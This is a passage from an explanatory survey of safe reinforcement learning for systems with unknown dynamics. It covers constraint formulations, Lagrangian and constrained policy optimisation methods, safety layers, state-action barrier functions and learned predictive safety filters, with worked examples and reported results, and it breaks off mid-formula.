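# Safe reinforcement learning under unknown dynamics: constraint handling with data-driven predictive control

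## What does safety mean for a controller that learns on a system it does not know?

Safe reinforcement learning studies how a machine can learn by trial and error while staying within limits that people have set. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, provides methods for improving behaviour from experience. Control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and cruise control, provides ways to prove that a physical system will stay within its limits. These proofs normally start from an accurate formula for how the machine responds to commands, which nobody has for many robots, vehicles and industrial plants.

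A reinforcement learning *agent* acts on a system one step at a time. At each step it observes the *state* (for a cart on a track, its position and speed), applies an *action* (a motor force) and receives a number, the *reward*, which scores the result. The rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes is its *policy*, and the law that gives the next state from the present state and action is the *dynamics*. With x for the state, u for the action and k for the step, the agent searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

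E[ r(x₀, u₀) + γ r(x₁, u₁) + γ² r(x₂, u₂) + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The technical name for this setting is a Markov decision process.

At first the agent does not know which actions earn high rewards, so it has to *explore* by trying some that may turn out badly. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a cart carrying a hinged pole that the agent must swing upright and balance. The agent usually takes the action it currently rates highest, but with probability ε it takes a random one. Random actions spoil some attempts, and performance can drop temporarily midway through training, but without them the agent could miss better actions it has never tried.

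A failed attempt on a simulated pole does no harm, but learning can involve many failures. In a car-racing task in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), DrQ-v2, a strong algorithm that learns from images, drove roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before its average score reached the ceiling for the task. Even then it did not avoid the grass entirely, because it was rewarded for its score. Other agents in the same comparison had no unsafe steps in training because they practised wholly inside a simulator learned from data, though that count excludes any unsafe steps taken to collect the data. Driving on grass in a video game does no damage, but the equivalent mistake for a walking robot is a fall. *SafeExplorer* (2026) gives hardware damage as a reason for reducing falls in training, although its own falls all happened in simulation.

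### What is unknown, and what is usually given

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write the dynamics as

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ),

where w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. "Unknown dynamics" means that no accurate formula for f is available. It rarely means total ignorance. Brunke and colleagues split f into a nominal part that engineers know beforehand and a remainder that has to come from data, for instance the effect of a payload whose mass distribution nobody has measured.

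Most methods assume that the safety limits, written g(x, u) ≤ 0, are given even when the dynamics f are unknown. The running example in Wang, Cohen and colleagues' *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) is a small race car that must stay inside the track borders, hold a speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s and turn no faster than π/3 radians per second. Writing down these limits does not require knowing how the car responds to the throttle. In *From Learning to Safety*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) take the constraint function as given and replace the formula for f with recorded transitions, each a triple of state, action and next state. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) likewise supply their algorithm with a set of failure states and some initial data.

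The assumption that all constraints are known can fail. Schoellig and colleagues allow for constraints that are partly or wholly unknown, in which case a controller can satisfy every constraint it was given and still cause harm.

### Three strengths of requirement

"Stay within the limits" has at least three meanings, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The mildest puts a budget on expected total cost. Let c(x, u) be 1 at each constraint violation (a time step at which the state or the action lies outside its permitted set) and 0 otherwise. The policy must then satisfy

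E[ Σₖ c(xₖ, uₖ) ] ≤ d

for some budget d. Maximising reward under such a budget is a *constrained Markov decision process*. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put its popularity down to the cost sum having the same structure as the reward sum, so that much of the existing theory carries over.

A stricter requirement bounds the probability of any violation during a run of T steps:

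P( xₖ ∈ C for every k from 0 to T ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where C is the permitted set and δ a small number such as 0.01. The strictest requirement permits no violation at any step:

g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0 for every k.

Two hypothetical policies show how these requirements differ. Each run lasts 100 steps, the cost is the number of steps spent outside the permitted set, and the budget for expected cost is d = 1. Policy A leaves the set for exactly one step in every run. Policy B stays inside in 99% of runs and spends all 100 steps outside in the other 1%. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both meet the budget. But the probability of a violation is 100% under A and 1% under B, so only B meets the probability bound with δ = 0.01. Neither policy meets the no-violation requirement. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states its guarantee in the budget form and notes that the cost of a single run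 may exceed d.

Limiting the expected number of violations also limits the probability of a violation, but the reverse does not hold. A run with any violation adds at least 1 to the count, so the probability of a violation can never exceed the expected number of violations. By this inequality, which Wachi and colleagues discuss, a budget of d = 0.01 ensures a violation probability of at most 1%. However, this tighter budget also excludes policy B, whose violation probability is already 1%, because its expected count is a hundred times the budget. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also point out that a suitable cost can imply the probability bound without being equivalent to it, and they treat the probability of a collision during an episode as a constraint in its own right.

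A small chance of violation at each step can become a large one over a long run. Brunke and colleagues' middle level of safety requires each constraint to hold with probability p at each time step. If p is 0.999 and the steps are independent, a run of 1,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of never violating a given constraint.

The right constraint strength depends on the consequences of a violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as with collisions or voltage limits in a power system, and softer ones where the limit expresses a preference or the system can recover. It also notes that hard constraints require accurate models, which are missing here because the dynamics are unknown. Hard constraints also need bounded disturbances. Eisele and colleagues allow unbounded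 noise, so they define safety only with high probability and over a finite number of steps.

### During training and after it

Any of these requirements can apply to the finished policy alone or to every policy the agent runs during learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the stricter version, in which each policy selected for execution must meet the cost budget under the true dynamics. Its theorem adds a second probability, since the budget holds in all episodes at once with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning. The *average* cost therefore very probably stays within budget throughout learning, but individual failures are still possible.

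An agent that can train in a good simulator only needs to be safe after training, but a good simulator is an accurate model of the dynamics. Without one, the agent has to do at least some of its training on the real system, where any constraint violations actually happen. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names planetary exploration and healthcare as applications where researchers require constraints to hold during training too.

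*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) states that methods that build safety into training give guarantees over the distribution of runs but do not ensure that the deployed robot satisfies its constraints in each state it meets. To address this, the paper adds a separate check on every command at execution time.

### Why checking the present state fails

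Suppose a cart is 4 m from a wall and rolling towards it at 3 m/s. Its brakes can decelerate it by at most 1 m/s², and its only constraint is that it must not touch the wall. The stopping distance from speed v at deceleration b is v²/(2b), which here is 9/2 = 4.5 m. To stop in time, the cart needed to start braking at 4.5 m, about a sixth of a second earlier. Even if it brakes now, it will hit the wall in two seconds at 1 m/s. A monitor that only compares the cart's position with the wall's will detect no violation until the cart hits the wall.

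According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

The remedy is to judge the cart by its margin, m = s − v²/(2b), where s is the distance to the wall and v²/(2b) is the stopping distance. Under full braking, both distances shrink at the rate v, so m stays constant until the cart stops. The states with m ≥ 0 therefore form an *invariant set*, a set of states that some controller can keep the system inside forever. Wang and colleagues call such a set control invariant, and use "forward invariant" for a set that the system never leaves under one particular policy. Lasting safety means being in an invariant set that lies entirely within the constraints. The cart at 4 m has m = −0.5, so it will hit the wall even under full braking.

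Full braking is the cart's *backup manoeuvre*, an action sequence known to keep the system safe. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) require a backup to bring the system into a small terminal set within a fixed time, without a violation on the way, and to hold it there afterwards. For the cart, the terminal set is standing still, clear of the wall. A backup need not be the best manoeuvre available, but a weak one needs more room. If the cart's only backup brakes at 0.5 m/s², it needs 9 m to stop from the same speed. Kim and colleagues also point out that a controller that judges safety by the backup may stop a robot that was about to steer safely round an obstacle, merely because braking in a straight line would have failed. Backups can also fail, and *SafeExplorer* notes this of its own recovery controller.

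Now suppose the dynamics are uncertain, and the braking strength is only known to lie between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s². The controller must assume the weakest brakes, so the safe stopping distance at 3 m/s becomes 9/1.6, or about 5.6 m. If the brakes are actually the strongest possible, 3.75 m would have been enough, and the controller rules out nearly two metres of safe track. This loss is called *conservatism*, and more data can reduce it. If tests narrow the range to between 0.95 and 1.05 m/s², the stopping distance falls to about 4.7 m. The cart has to brake to collect those data, and until it has them, it must start braking at least 5.6 m before the point where it has to stop.

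The controller needs some bound on the unknown dynamics from the start. If the brakes might be arbitrarily weak, no distance is safe, however well the controller calculates. More generally, Brunke and colleagues argue that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement.

### Planning, filtering and three ways to predict

*Model predictive control* (MPC) uses an optimiser to plan several steps ahead, searching for the best sequence of actions whose predicted states all respect the limits. It applies the first action and then plans again, which lets it correct for prediction errors. Robust versions plan against stricter limits than the real ones to leave room for these errors. If the plan is too short, it can respect every limit and still lead to a crash. For example, a one-second plan allows the cart at 4 m to brake for a second, travel 2.5 m and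 end 1.5 m from the wall. But the cart is then still moving at 2 m/s and needs 2 m to stop. Designers therefore commonly require the plan to end inside an invariant set.

A *safety filter* checks each action the learning agent proposes and replaces it with a safe one when needed. Wang and colleagues divide it into a fallback policy, a monitor that decides whether the proposed action preserves safety, and a method for intervening when it does not. Suppose the cart brakes at exactly 1 m/s², so it needs 4.5 m to stop from 3 m/s, and the agent proposes to coast at that speed for half a second. From 7 m away, the monitor accepts because the cart would still have 5.5 m left to stop. From 5.5 m, it refuses because only 4 m would remain. Some filters then switch to the fallback, while others use the acceptable action closest to the proposal. A *predictive safety filter* accepts an action only if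 a safe plan can follow it. When Schoellig and colleagues added a filter to their pole-balancing agent, with limits on the cart's position, the agent kept to the limits and reached high scores with fewer interactions. This is one teaching example in simulation, but it shows that a filter need not slow learning.

MPC and safety filters both depend on predicting what an action will do. He et al. observe that almost all safety filters rely on a mathematical model, either derived from physics or estimated. Three families of methods deal with the lack of an accurate model in different ways.

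*Model-free methods* learn the policy from the outcomes of trials, without building a model to predict the next state. According to the comparison by Schoellig et al., they need little prior knowledge but a lot of data, and have no guarantees of their own. *Learned-model methods* fit a dynamics model to data and use it to plan or filter actions, so their safety depends on how well they account for the model's errors. *Data-driven predictive control* plans and replans as MPC does, but predicts directly from recorded trajectories or from the set of all models consistent with them. Its best-known form, DeePC (data-enabled predictive control), predicts by combining columns of a matrix of recorded trajectories. Some methods cross these categories. For example, He et al. learn a safety filter directly from transitions, without a dynamics model.

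A model-free agent would change how it brakes the cart after runs that ended in or near the wall. A learned-model controller would estimate the braking strength from past runs and plan with both the estimate and its error. A data-driven predictive controller would predict the current run by combining recorded braking runs, or plan for every braking strength consistent with the records.

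## How do model-free methods handle constraints, and what can they promise?

Most model-free methods express safety as a budget on expected cost, the form that defines a constrained Markov decision process. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, allow any number of cost functions, each with its own limit. For a single cost, write J(π) for the expected total discounted reward of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total discounted cost. The problem is then to

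maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Linear programming solves this problem exactly if the system has finitely many states and actions and its transition probabilities are known. When the dynamics are unknown, the agent has to run a policy, measure its average reward and cost over some episodes, and adjust the policy.

### Putting a price on violations

The oldest way to adjust is the *Lagrangian method*, which turns the budget into a penalty. It introduces a weight λ ≥ 0, the multiplier, and looks for the policy that solves

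max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of [ J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d) ].

This max-min problem has the same solution as the original. If a policy exceeds its budget, the inner minimisation can increase λ without limit and push the bracket towards minus infinity, so the policy cannot be the maximum. If a policy is within budget, the bracket is lowest at λ = 0, which leaves only the reward J(π).

In practice the algorithm alternates between the two variables. It improves the policy for the current λ, then takes a small step in λ that lowers the bracket. The slope of the bracket in λ is −(J_C(π) − d), so a downhill step of size α gives

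λ ← max( 0, λ + α (J_C(π) − d) ).

The penalty weight λ rises when measured cost exceeds the budget and falls when cost is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned weight on constraint violation. Adding this penalty to an existing algorithm takes little code. Many algorithms use the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the long-run result is if the agent takes that action now instead of following its policy. The Lagrangian version replaces the reward advantage A_R with A_R − λA_C, where A_C is the advantage computed for cost. An action with A_R = 3 and A_C = 2 becomes more likely when λ = 1 and less likely when λ = 2.

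A toy problem shows how the price behaves during learning. Suppose a robot's policy consists of one number, its speed v. An episode earns a reward of 20v − v² and costs 5v, and the budget is 25. Without the budget the best speed is 10, which costs 50. With the budget it is 5. For a given λ the best speed is 10 − 2.5λ, with cost 50 − 12.5λ, so the correct price is λ = 2. If the robot finds the best speed for each λ before λ changes, and λ starts at zero, the costs of its successive policies are:

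| Step size α | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 50 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 26.6 |
| 0.12 | 50 | 12.5 | 31.3 | 21.9 | 26.6 |
| 0.16 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

With the smallest step, the cost converges to 25 from above, so every policy along the way exceeds the budget. With the middle step, the cost swings above and below 25 before settling, and with the largest it never settles. In all three rows, the first policy's cost is twice the budget because the penalty weight changes only after the robot has run a policy and measured its cost.

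Starting with a high multiplier avoids the early violations but can reduce reward. At λ = 4 the toy robot stands still and earns nothing. Achiam and colleagues saw something similar when they started the multiplier at 1,000 in their simplest tasks: the agents respected the constraint, but their reward could fall substantially. The protection may also be temporary, because the multiplier falls while the agent behaves cautiously, and the agent may then learn a more dangerous skill. In one of their tasks, a simulated four-legged robot kept approximately to its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its constraint cost then rose sharply before the multiplier had increased enough to bring it back down.

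If the budget is zero, the update can never lower λ, because measured cost cannot be negative. It raises λ only after a violation. A Lagrangian agent therefore cannot learn to avoid a type of failure without experiencing it, unless someone gives it a cost that rises before the failure.

### Limiting how far each update can go

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to make every policy during training satisfy its cost limit, at least approximately. At each update, CPO computes a new Lagrange multiplier so that the next policy's predicted cost meets the limit, rather than carrying the multiplier over from the previous update.

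To predict that cost, CPO starts from an exact identity. For a current policy π and a new policy π′,

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_C(s, a) ],

where A_C is the cost advantage under π, and the average runs over the states s that π′ visits and the actions a that it takes there. The agent has not run π′ yet, so it does not know which states π′ will visit. CPO substitutes the states that the current policy visited. This is accurate when the two policies are similar, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on the method, notes that the approximation has the same value and the same gradient as the true quantity at the current policy.

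To keep the policies similar, CPO only searches within a *trust region*, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most δ. (KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) Each update therefore maximises the predicted reward subject to predicted cost ≤ d and divergence ≤ δ. Achiam and colleagues proved that the true cost of the resulting policy satisfies

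J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage.

The bound is very loose at ordinary settings. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the second term allows the cost to exceed its limit by about 1,400. But if the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound is higher than even the worst policy's cost. Reducing the permitted excess to 5 with the same γ and ε would require δ of about 0.00000013. Achiam and colleagues derived an update that guarantees the constraint exactly, but judged that its steps would be too small in practice and proposed CPO as an approximation to it.

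Evidence of how CPO behaves in practice therefore comes mostly from experiments. Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid in simulation. In one task, the robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. In the other, which excluded the humanoid, they earned reward for collecting apples but had to avoid bombs. CPO drove cost almost exactly to the limit in the point-mass tasks and approximately enforced the limit in the others. The Lagrangian baseline usually ended within the limit but sometimes exceeded it during training. A fixed penalty did worse. In the four-legged robot's circle task, a penalty weight of 1 produced policies with very large costs, while a weight of 5 produced policies that never earned any reward.

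Sampling and approximation errors can still push CPO over its cost limit, sometimes so far that no policy in the trust region meets the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step that aims only to reduce cost. In most tasks, the agent's cost also included an extra term, the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed time according to a learned model. This term compensated for much of the remaining error, but it means that those experiments were not wholly model-free.

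### How Lagrangian methods perform now

The plain Lagrangian update adds up past budget errors, which makes it the integral part of a PID feedback controller. In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. *CSPO* (2026) describes a version that also divides the objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier does not produce enormous policy updates. The extra terms are meant to reduce oscillation and overshoot, but they add settings to tune.

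Recent results suggest that the tuning is difficult. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied the derivative gain in two simulated car tasks, CarPush and CarButton. In CarPush, lowering the gain from 1 to 0.001 raised the violation rate from 50.55% to 99.80% and the average cost from 35 to 121. In CarButton, the violation rate was at least 99.8% at each of the three gains tested, although the size of the violations varied by a factor of two. The paper attributes these results to sensitivity to the gain. That explanation fits CarPush, but in CarButton none of the tested gains kept the violation rate low.

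Tuning is harder with several constraints. In *LOCU* (2026), PID control of the multipliers kept costs fairly steady at their limits only within a narrow range of settings, such as an integral gain of 0.001, even though the method had appeared robust in earlier tests with a single constraint. Both papers propose competing algorithms, so there was little incentive to find the best settings for the PID version. Their results still show that users cannot expect the default settings to carry over to a new task.

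Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of the instability to the Lagrangian being linear in λ for a fixed policy. Its minimum over λ therefore lies at one end of the permitted range, so the exact best response jumps between λ = 0 and the largest allowed value as cost crosses the budget (a bang-bang response). Their method changes the objective for λ so that its minimum can lie between these extremes, and finds that minimum with a short numerical search. They report that it met the mean-cost budget in all six settings they tested. So current methods of this type can meet a budget at the end of training, at least in simulation, but that budget still limits only the mean cost.

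The multiplier responds only to the mean cost, so rare disasters and frequent small costs have the same effect on it if their means are equal. Suppose the budget d is 25 and, out of 100 episodes, 90 have no cost and 10 have a cost of 250. The mean is 25, so J_C(π) − d = 0 and the multiplier does not change. The algorithm can therefore converge to a policy that fails badly in one episode out of ten.

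Small samples also make the measured cost unreliable. If the agent measures this policy over batches of 20 episodes, about 12% of batches will contain no bad episode. The measured cost is then zero, and the update lowers the penalty even though the policy is no safer. Schoellig and colleagues note that model-free reinforcement learning does not model its estimation errors explicitly, so the update does not account for the possibility that a batch had no bad episodes by chance.

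### Correcting one action at a time

A limit that has to hold at every step calls for a check on each action before the system carries it out. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built such a check without learning to predict the whole next state. Their method, which some later comparisons abbreviate to SECAS, predicts only the quantities that have limits, such as the temperature in a data centre or the distance to a wall. For such a *safety signal* c with upper limit C, they assume that

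c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa,

where a is the action and a small neural network g outputs how strongly each part of the action affects the signal in state s. The network learns from recorded triples of state, action and next state. The method is thus model-free only in a limited sense, because it does learn a one-step model of the constraint signal.

A *safety layer* then replaces the agent's proposed action μ with the closest action that the model predicts to be safe:

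minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c(s) + gᵀa ≤ C.

If the proposal already meets the limit, nothing changes. Otherwise the closest safe action lies exactly on the boundary, and the shortest route there runs along g, so a = μ − λg for some λ > 0. Substituting this into c(s) + gᵀa = C and solving for λ gives the whole correction in closed form:

λ = max( 0, (c(s) + gᵀμ − C) / gᵀg ),  a = μ − λg.

Suppose a server room is at 26.5 °C with a limit of 27 °C. The action has two parts, extra computing load and extra cooling. With g = (2, −1), a unit of load adds 2 °C and a unit of cooling removes 1 °C. The agent proposes μ = (0.5, 0), which would bring the room to 27.5 °C. The excess is 0.5 and gᵀg = 5, so λ = 0.1 and the corrected action is (0.3, 0.1). The layer has cut some load and added some cooling, which brings the predicted temperature to exactly 27 °C. The formula is valid if at most one constraint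 needs correcting at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider this reasonable for an object that avoids walls, since usually only one wall is closest.

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball that had to follow a target inside a box and two with a spaceship that had to reach a target without touching the walls. After each training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and checked whether it ended in a violation. No evaluation episode with the safety layer did, in any of the 10 repetitions of each task. The same learning algorithm with a penalty near the walls instead of the layer had many violations at every penalty margin they tried. The layer also sped up learning, and in the spaceship tasks only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target reliably.

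The count of zero excludes violations during the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that supplied the data for g. Those episodes ended when time ran out or the object violated a constraint. Dalal and colleagues argue that on real equipment a cautious backup controller would take over at that point. They also found that when they kept one random action for a whole episode instead of drawing a new one at each step, g predicted its data better but the layer protected the agent less well.

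The method's main limit is that it looks only one step ahead. The cart from the previous section, rolling at 3 m/s, needs 4.5 m to stop. If a step lasts 0.1 s, the cart covers 0.3 m per step, so even a perfect one-step prediction of its distance from the wall would show no problem until the wall was 0.3 m away. The linear formula also predicts that the signal will not change when the action is zero, whereas a coasting cart keeps moving. Dalal and colleagues deal with momentum by setting the limit inside the real one, 0.05 from each wall in a corridor of width 1. That was enough for their spaceship, but the cart would need a margin of 4.5 m at this speed and more if it went faster. They state that the approach suits physical systems in which actions have fairly short-term consequences.

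To look further ahead, a method must measure an action's long-run danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) introduced SAILR, which decides whether to intervene using the proposed action's cost advantage, which is how much more dangerous that action is in the long run than a reference behaviour. If the cart coasts for half a second from 5.5 m, it has too little room left to stop. Coasting therefore has a large cost advantage over braking, and a suitable rule would block it.

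SAILR combines this rule with an unconstrained learning algorithm. The rule and the real system together define a substitute learning problem for the agent. SAILR's guarantee covers both training and deployment, but it requires the intervention rule to belong to a class that the paper calls admissible and the learning algorithm to find a policy within some ε of the best one for the substitute problem. A designer may be able to check the rule in advance, but ε is harder to establish because a deep reinforcement learning run does not normally show how far its policy is from the optimum.

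### A barrier function that scores actions

He and colleagues extend the idea of scoring actions by asking what a score must satisfy to guarantee safety forever. They start with the *control barrier function*, a function B(x) that is zero or negative on a set of safe states. From each of these states, some action must lead to a next state where B is again zero or negative. For the cart, B could be the stopping distance minus the distance to the wall. However, a filter needs the dynamics f to compute B at the *next* state.

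A *state-action control barrier function* avoids this by taking the action as an input. It is a function Q(x, u), together with a set S of safe states, that meets three conditions:

1. S is not empty, and every state in S satisfies the constraints.
2. In every state in S, at least one permitted action has Q(x, u) ≤ 0.
3. From any state in S, every permitted action with Q(x, u) ≤ 0 leads to a state that is also in S.

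Safety follows by induction. If the system starts in S, at least one action passes the test Q ≤ 0, and any action that passes keeps the system in S, where the same argument applies. The filter only has to evaluate Q for candidate actions and choose the passing one closest to the agent's proposal. If the cart coasts at 3 m/s for half a second and can then brake at 1 m/s², Q would be −1 at a distance of 7 m and +0.5 at 5.5 m. The filter would accept coasting at 7 m and reject it at 5.5 m. It wouldn't have to calculate where the cart would end up, because Q already accounts for this.

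He and colleagues give three ways to learn Q from recorded transitions (x, u, x⁺), where x⁺ is the observed next state. If someone already has a valid barrier function B, each transition yields a training label,

Q(x, u) = max( h(x), B(x⁺)/β ),

where h(x) ≤ 0 expresses the constraints and β, between 0 and 1, limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe set. A neural network then fits these labels. It is the simplest method, but a designer who does not know the dynamics will rarely have a valid B.

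An expert controller can replace B. The designer runs the expert from many starting points and marks the states on runs that stay within the constraints and reach the target. The network learns a score that accepts the expert's actions in those states and rejects actions that lead out of them. The resulting safe set cannot be larger than the region in which the expert succeeds.

The remaining method uses reinforcement learning and needs only transitions. It looks for a Q that satisfies

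Q(x, u) = max( h(x), min over u⁺ of Q(x⁺, u⁺) ).

This Q is the worst constraint value the system will reach if it takes action u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Instead of adding up rewards, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, the equation keeps track of the worst moment. In theory it recovers the largest possible safe set. (For systems whose nonlinear terms are known, He and colleagues also construct Q by convex optimisation, although the safe set they obtained this way was conservative.)

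A learned Q will never be exact, so they allow for errors of up to ε anywhere. The designer tightens the state constraints by 2βε/(1 − β), and the filter accepts actions with a learned score of up to (1 + β)ε/(1 − β) instead of zero. The filter's test is loosened because an error in Q could otherwise leave no acceptable action.

For example, let β = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, so the constraints tighten by 0.1 and the filter accepts scores up to 0.15. Suppose the system is in a state with B ≤ 0.1. Some action there has a true score of at most 0.1, and hence a learned score of at most 0.15, so the filter can always accept at least one action. Any action it accepts has a true score of at most 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. By the definition of Q, B at the next state is at most β × 0.2 = 0.1. The system therefore never leaves the set B ≤ 0.1, and the tightening ensures that this set lies within the original constraints.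 With β = 0.9 and the same error, the constraints would have to tighten by 0.9, so the guarantee requires much tighter constraints as β approaches 1.

This analysis covers learning from a known barrier function and, with slightly different constants, learning from an expert. It does not cover the reinforcement learning method, because there β = 1 and the formulas divide by zero. That method also lacks the discounting that normally limits errors as they pass from one step to the next, so its error could grow without bound.

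He and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target among obstacles. For the main comparison, they used the Q learned by reinforcement learning, because its safe set was larger. They compared it with an indirect filter, which first learned a dynamics model and then a barrier function from that model. The proposed actions came from either a potential field, which pulls the vehicle towards the target, or DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. Each controller had an "unsafe" version that ignored obstacles and a "safe" version with a repulsive force or a penalty. The table gives the share of 141 starting points from which the vehicle completed its run without a violation, with the total cost in brackets (lower means closer to the target for longer).

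| Controller | No filter | Indirect filter | He and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe potential field | 58.16% (114) | 79.43% (137) | 100% (154) |
| Safe potential field | 81.56% (373) | 80.85% (521) | 100% (156) |
| Unsafe DDPG | 70.92% (120) | 79.43% (141) | 96.45% (188) |
| Safe DDPG | 82.27% (561) | 89.36% (571) | 100% (612) |

The new filter was safest in every row, and it took under 3 milliseconds per decision. He et al. think the indirect filter did worse because errors in its dynamics model and in its barrier function added up. Filtering raised the total cost of both unsafe controllers, as expected when a vehicle has to drive round obstacles it previously drove through. An agent trained with the constraint Q ≤ 0 from the start also completed every run safely, at a total cost of 174, compared with 188 for unsafe DDPG with the filter added afterwards.

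The 96.45% corresponds to five failures in 141 runs. All the runs started within the safe set that the filter had learned, so a correct Q would have prevented all five. The paper's best results come from the version of the method that has no guarantee.

The method also needs a lot of data that would be unsafe to collect on a real vehicle. The network learned from a million random state-action samples, drawn from a region that extended beyond the permitted one. He and colleagues acknowledge that collecting transitions will inevitably violate constraints, and suggest using a simulator. But a simulator needs a model of the dynamics, and they say the gap between simulation and reality needs further analysis.

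### Learning the constraints of a predictive filter

Another approach keeps the structure of a predictive safety filter and learns its numbers. For a linear system xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, a predictive filter looks for the plan whose first action is closest to the proposal and whose states and actions all respect the limits. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that this search is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

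minimise ½yᵀPy + qᵀy subject to Hy + Wx + b ≥ 0.

Here y is the planned sequence of actions and x is the present state. P and q depend only on the proposal and on how the filter measures closeness to it. H, W and b depend on the dynamics, and an engineer would normally calculate them from A and B. Yin and colleagues instead learn them by reinforcement learning. The training reward penalizes each step that violates a constraint and deviation from the proposed action, and it adds a bonus when the filter leaves a proposal almost unchanged. This filter too can learn what is dangerous only from violations in training.

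They tested it on a cart-pole, a double integrator (a point mass that a force pushes along a line) and a system of four water tanks, all in simulation. A standard controller supplied the proposals, and they added random noise with an average of n to make the proposals dangerous. On the cart-pole, the percentage of steps with a violation over 100 episodes was:

| Filter | Balancing, n = 5 | Balancing, n = 8 | Tracking, n = 5 | Tracking, n = 8 |
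|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.67 | 85.31 | 23.31 | 97.33 |
| Model-based predictive filter | 0.00 | failed | 68.08 | failed |
| Learned neural network | 7.37 | 9.56 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Learned quadratic program | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"Failed" means the solver found no plan that satisfied the constraints. The learned quadratic program also needed about 36 times fewer arithmetic operations per step than the model-based filter, partly because it has only four planning variables and stops after a fixed number of solver iterations. It changed the proposed actions far less than the plain neural network did, by a factor of six in the tracking task with n = 5.

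The model-based filter was at a disadvantage on the simulated cart-pole because it planned with a linear approximation of a nonlinear system. On the water tanks, which have linear dynamics, all three filters prevented every violation, and at higher noise levels the model-based filter changed the standard controller's proposals less than the learned one did. The double integrator is also linear, yet at the highest noise level the model-based filter failed in both balancing and tracking, while the learned quadratic program had no violations. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the model-based filter's limited planning horizon, which can let the system drift into states it cannot recover from. The learned filter can therefore outperform even a filter with an accurate model, but it did not do so on every system.

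The quadratic form also makes it possible to check the filter after training. Yin and colleagues test whether the filter, given any state in a safe set Gx ≤ c and any proposed action, could choose an action that takes the system out of the set. They write this as a worst-case search and represent the filter by the optimality conditions of its quadratic program. The exact search is hard, but a standard relaxation gives a bound on its result. If the bound rules out leaving the set, the filter keeps the system in the set at every future step, from any starting state in the set and for any proposed actions.

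The certificate depends on assumptions that the experiments do not all meet. It holds only for linear dynamics, which excludes the cart-pole. It also assumes that the solver runs to the exact optimum, whereas the trained filter gets its speed from stopping early. Yin and colleagues report measured violation rates but no computed certificate for any of the three systems. Most importantly, the worst-case search contains the matrices A and B, so certifying the filter requires a model even though training it does not.

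For example, suppose the dynamics are x⁺ = x + bu with the constraint x ≤ 1, and training has produced a filter that limits the action to u ≤ 1 − x. If b = 1, the next state is at most x + (1 − x) = 1, so the constraint always holds. If b = 1.2, the same filter allows u = 1 at x = 0, and the next state is 1.2, which violates the constraint. To guarantee that the filter is safe, the designer needs to know at least that b does not exceed 1.

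## How does a learned dynamics model let a controller check an action before taking it?

Yin and colleagues needed a model of the dynamics to certify their filter, but not to train it. A controller can also use a model while running, to search for a safe plan before it takes a proposed action.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, built this check for reinforcement learning and named it the predictive safety filter. At each step the agent proposes an action u_prop, and an optimiser searches for a plan of N actions, u₀ to u_N₋₁:

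minimise ‖u₀ − u_prop‖
subject to
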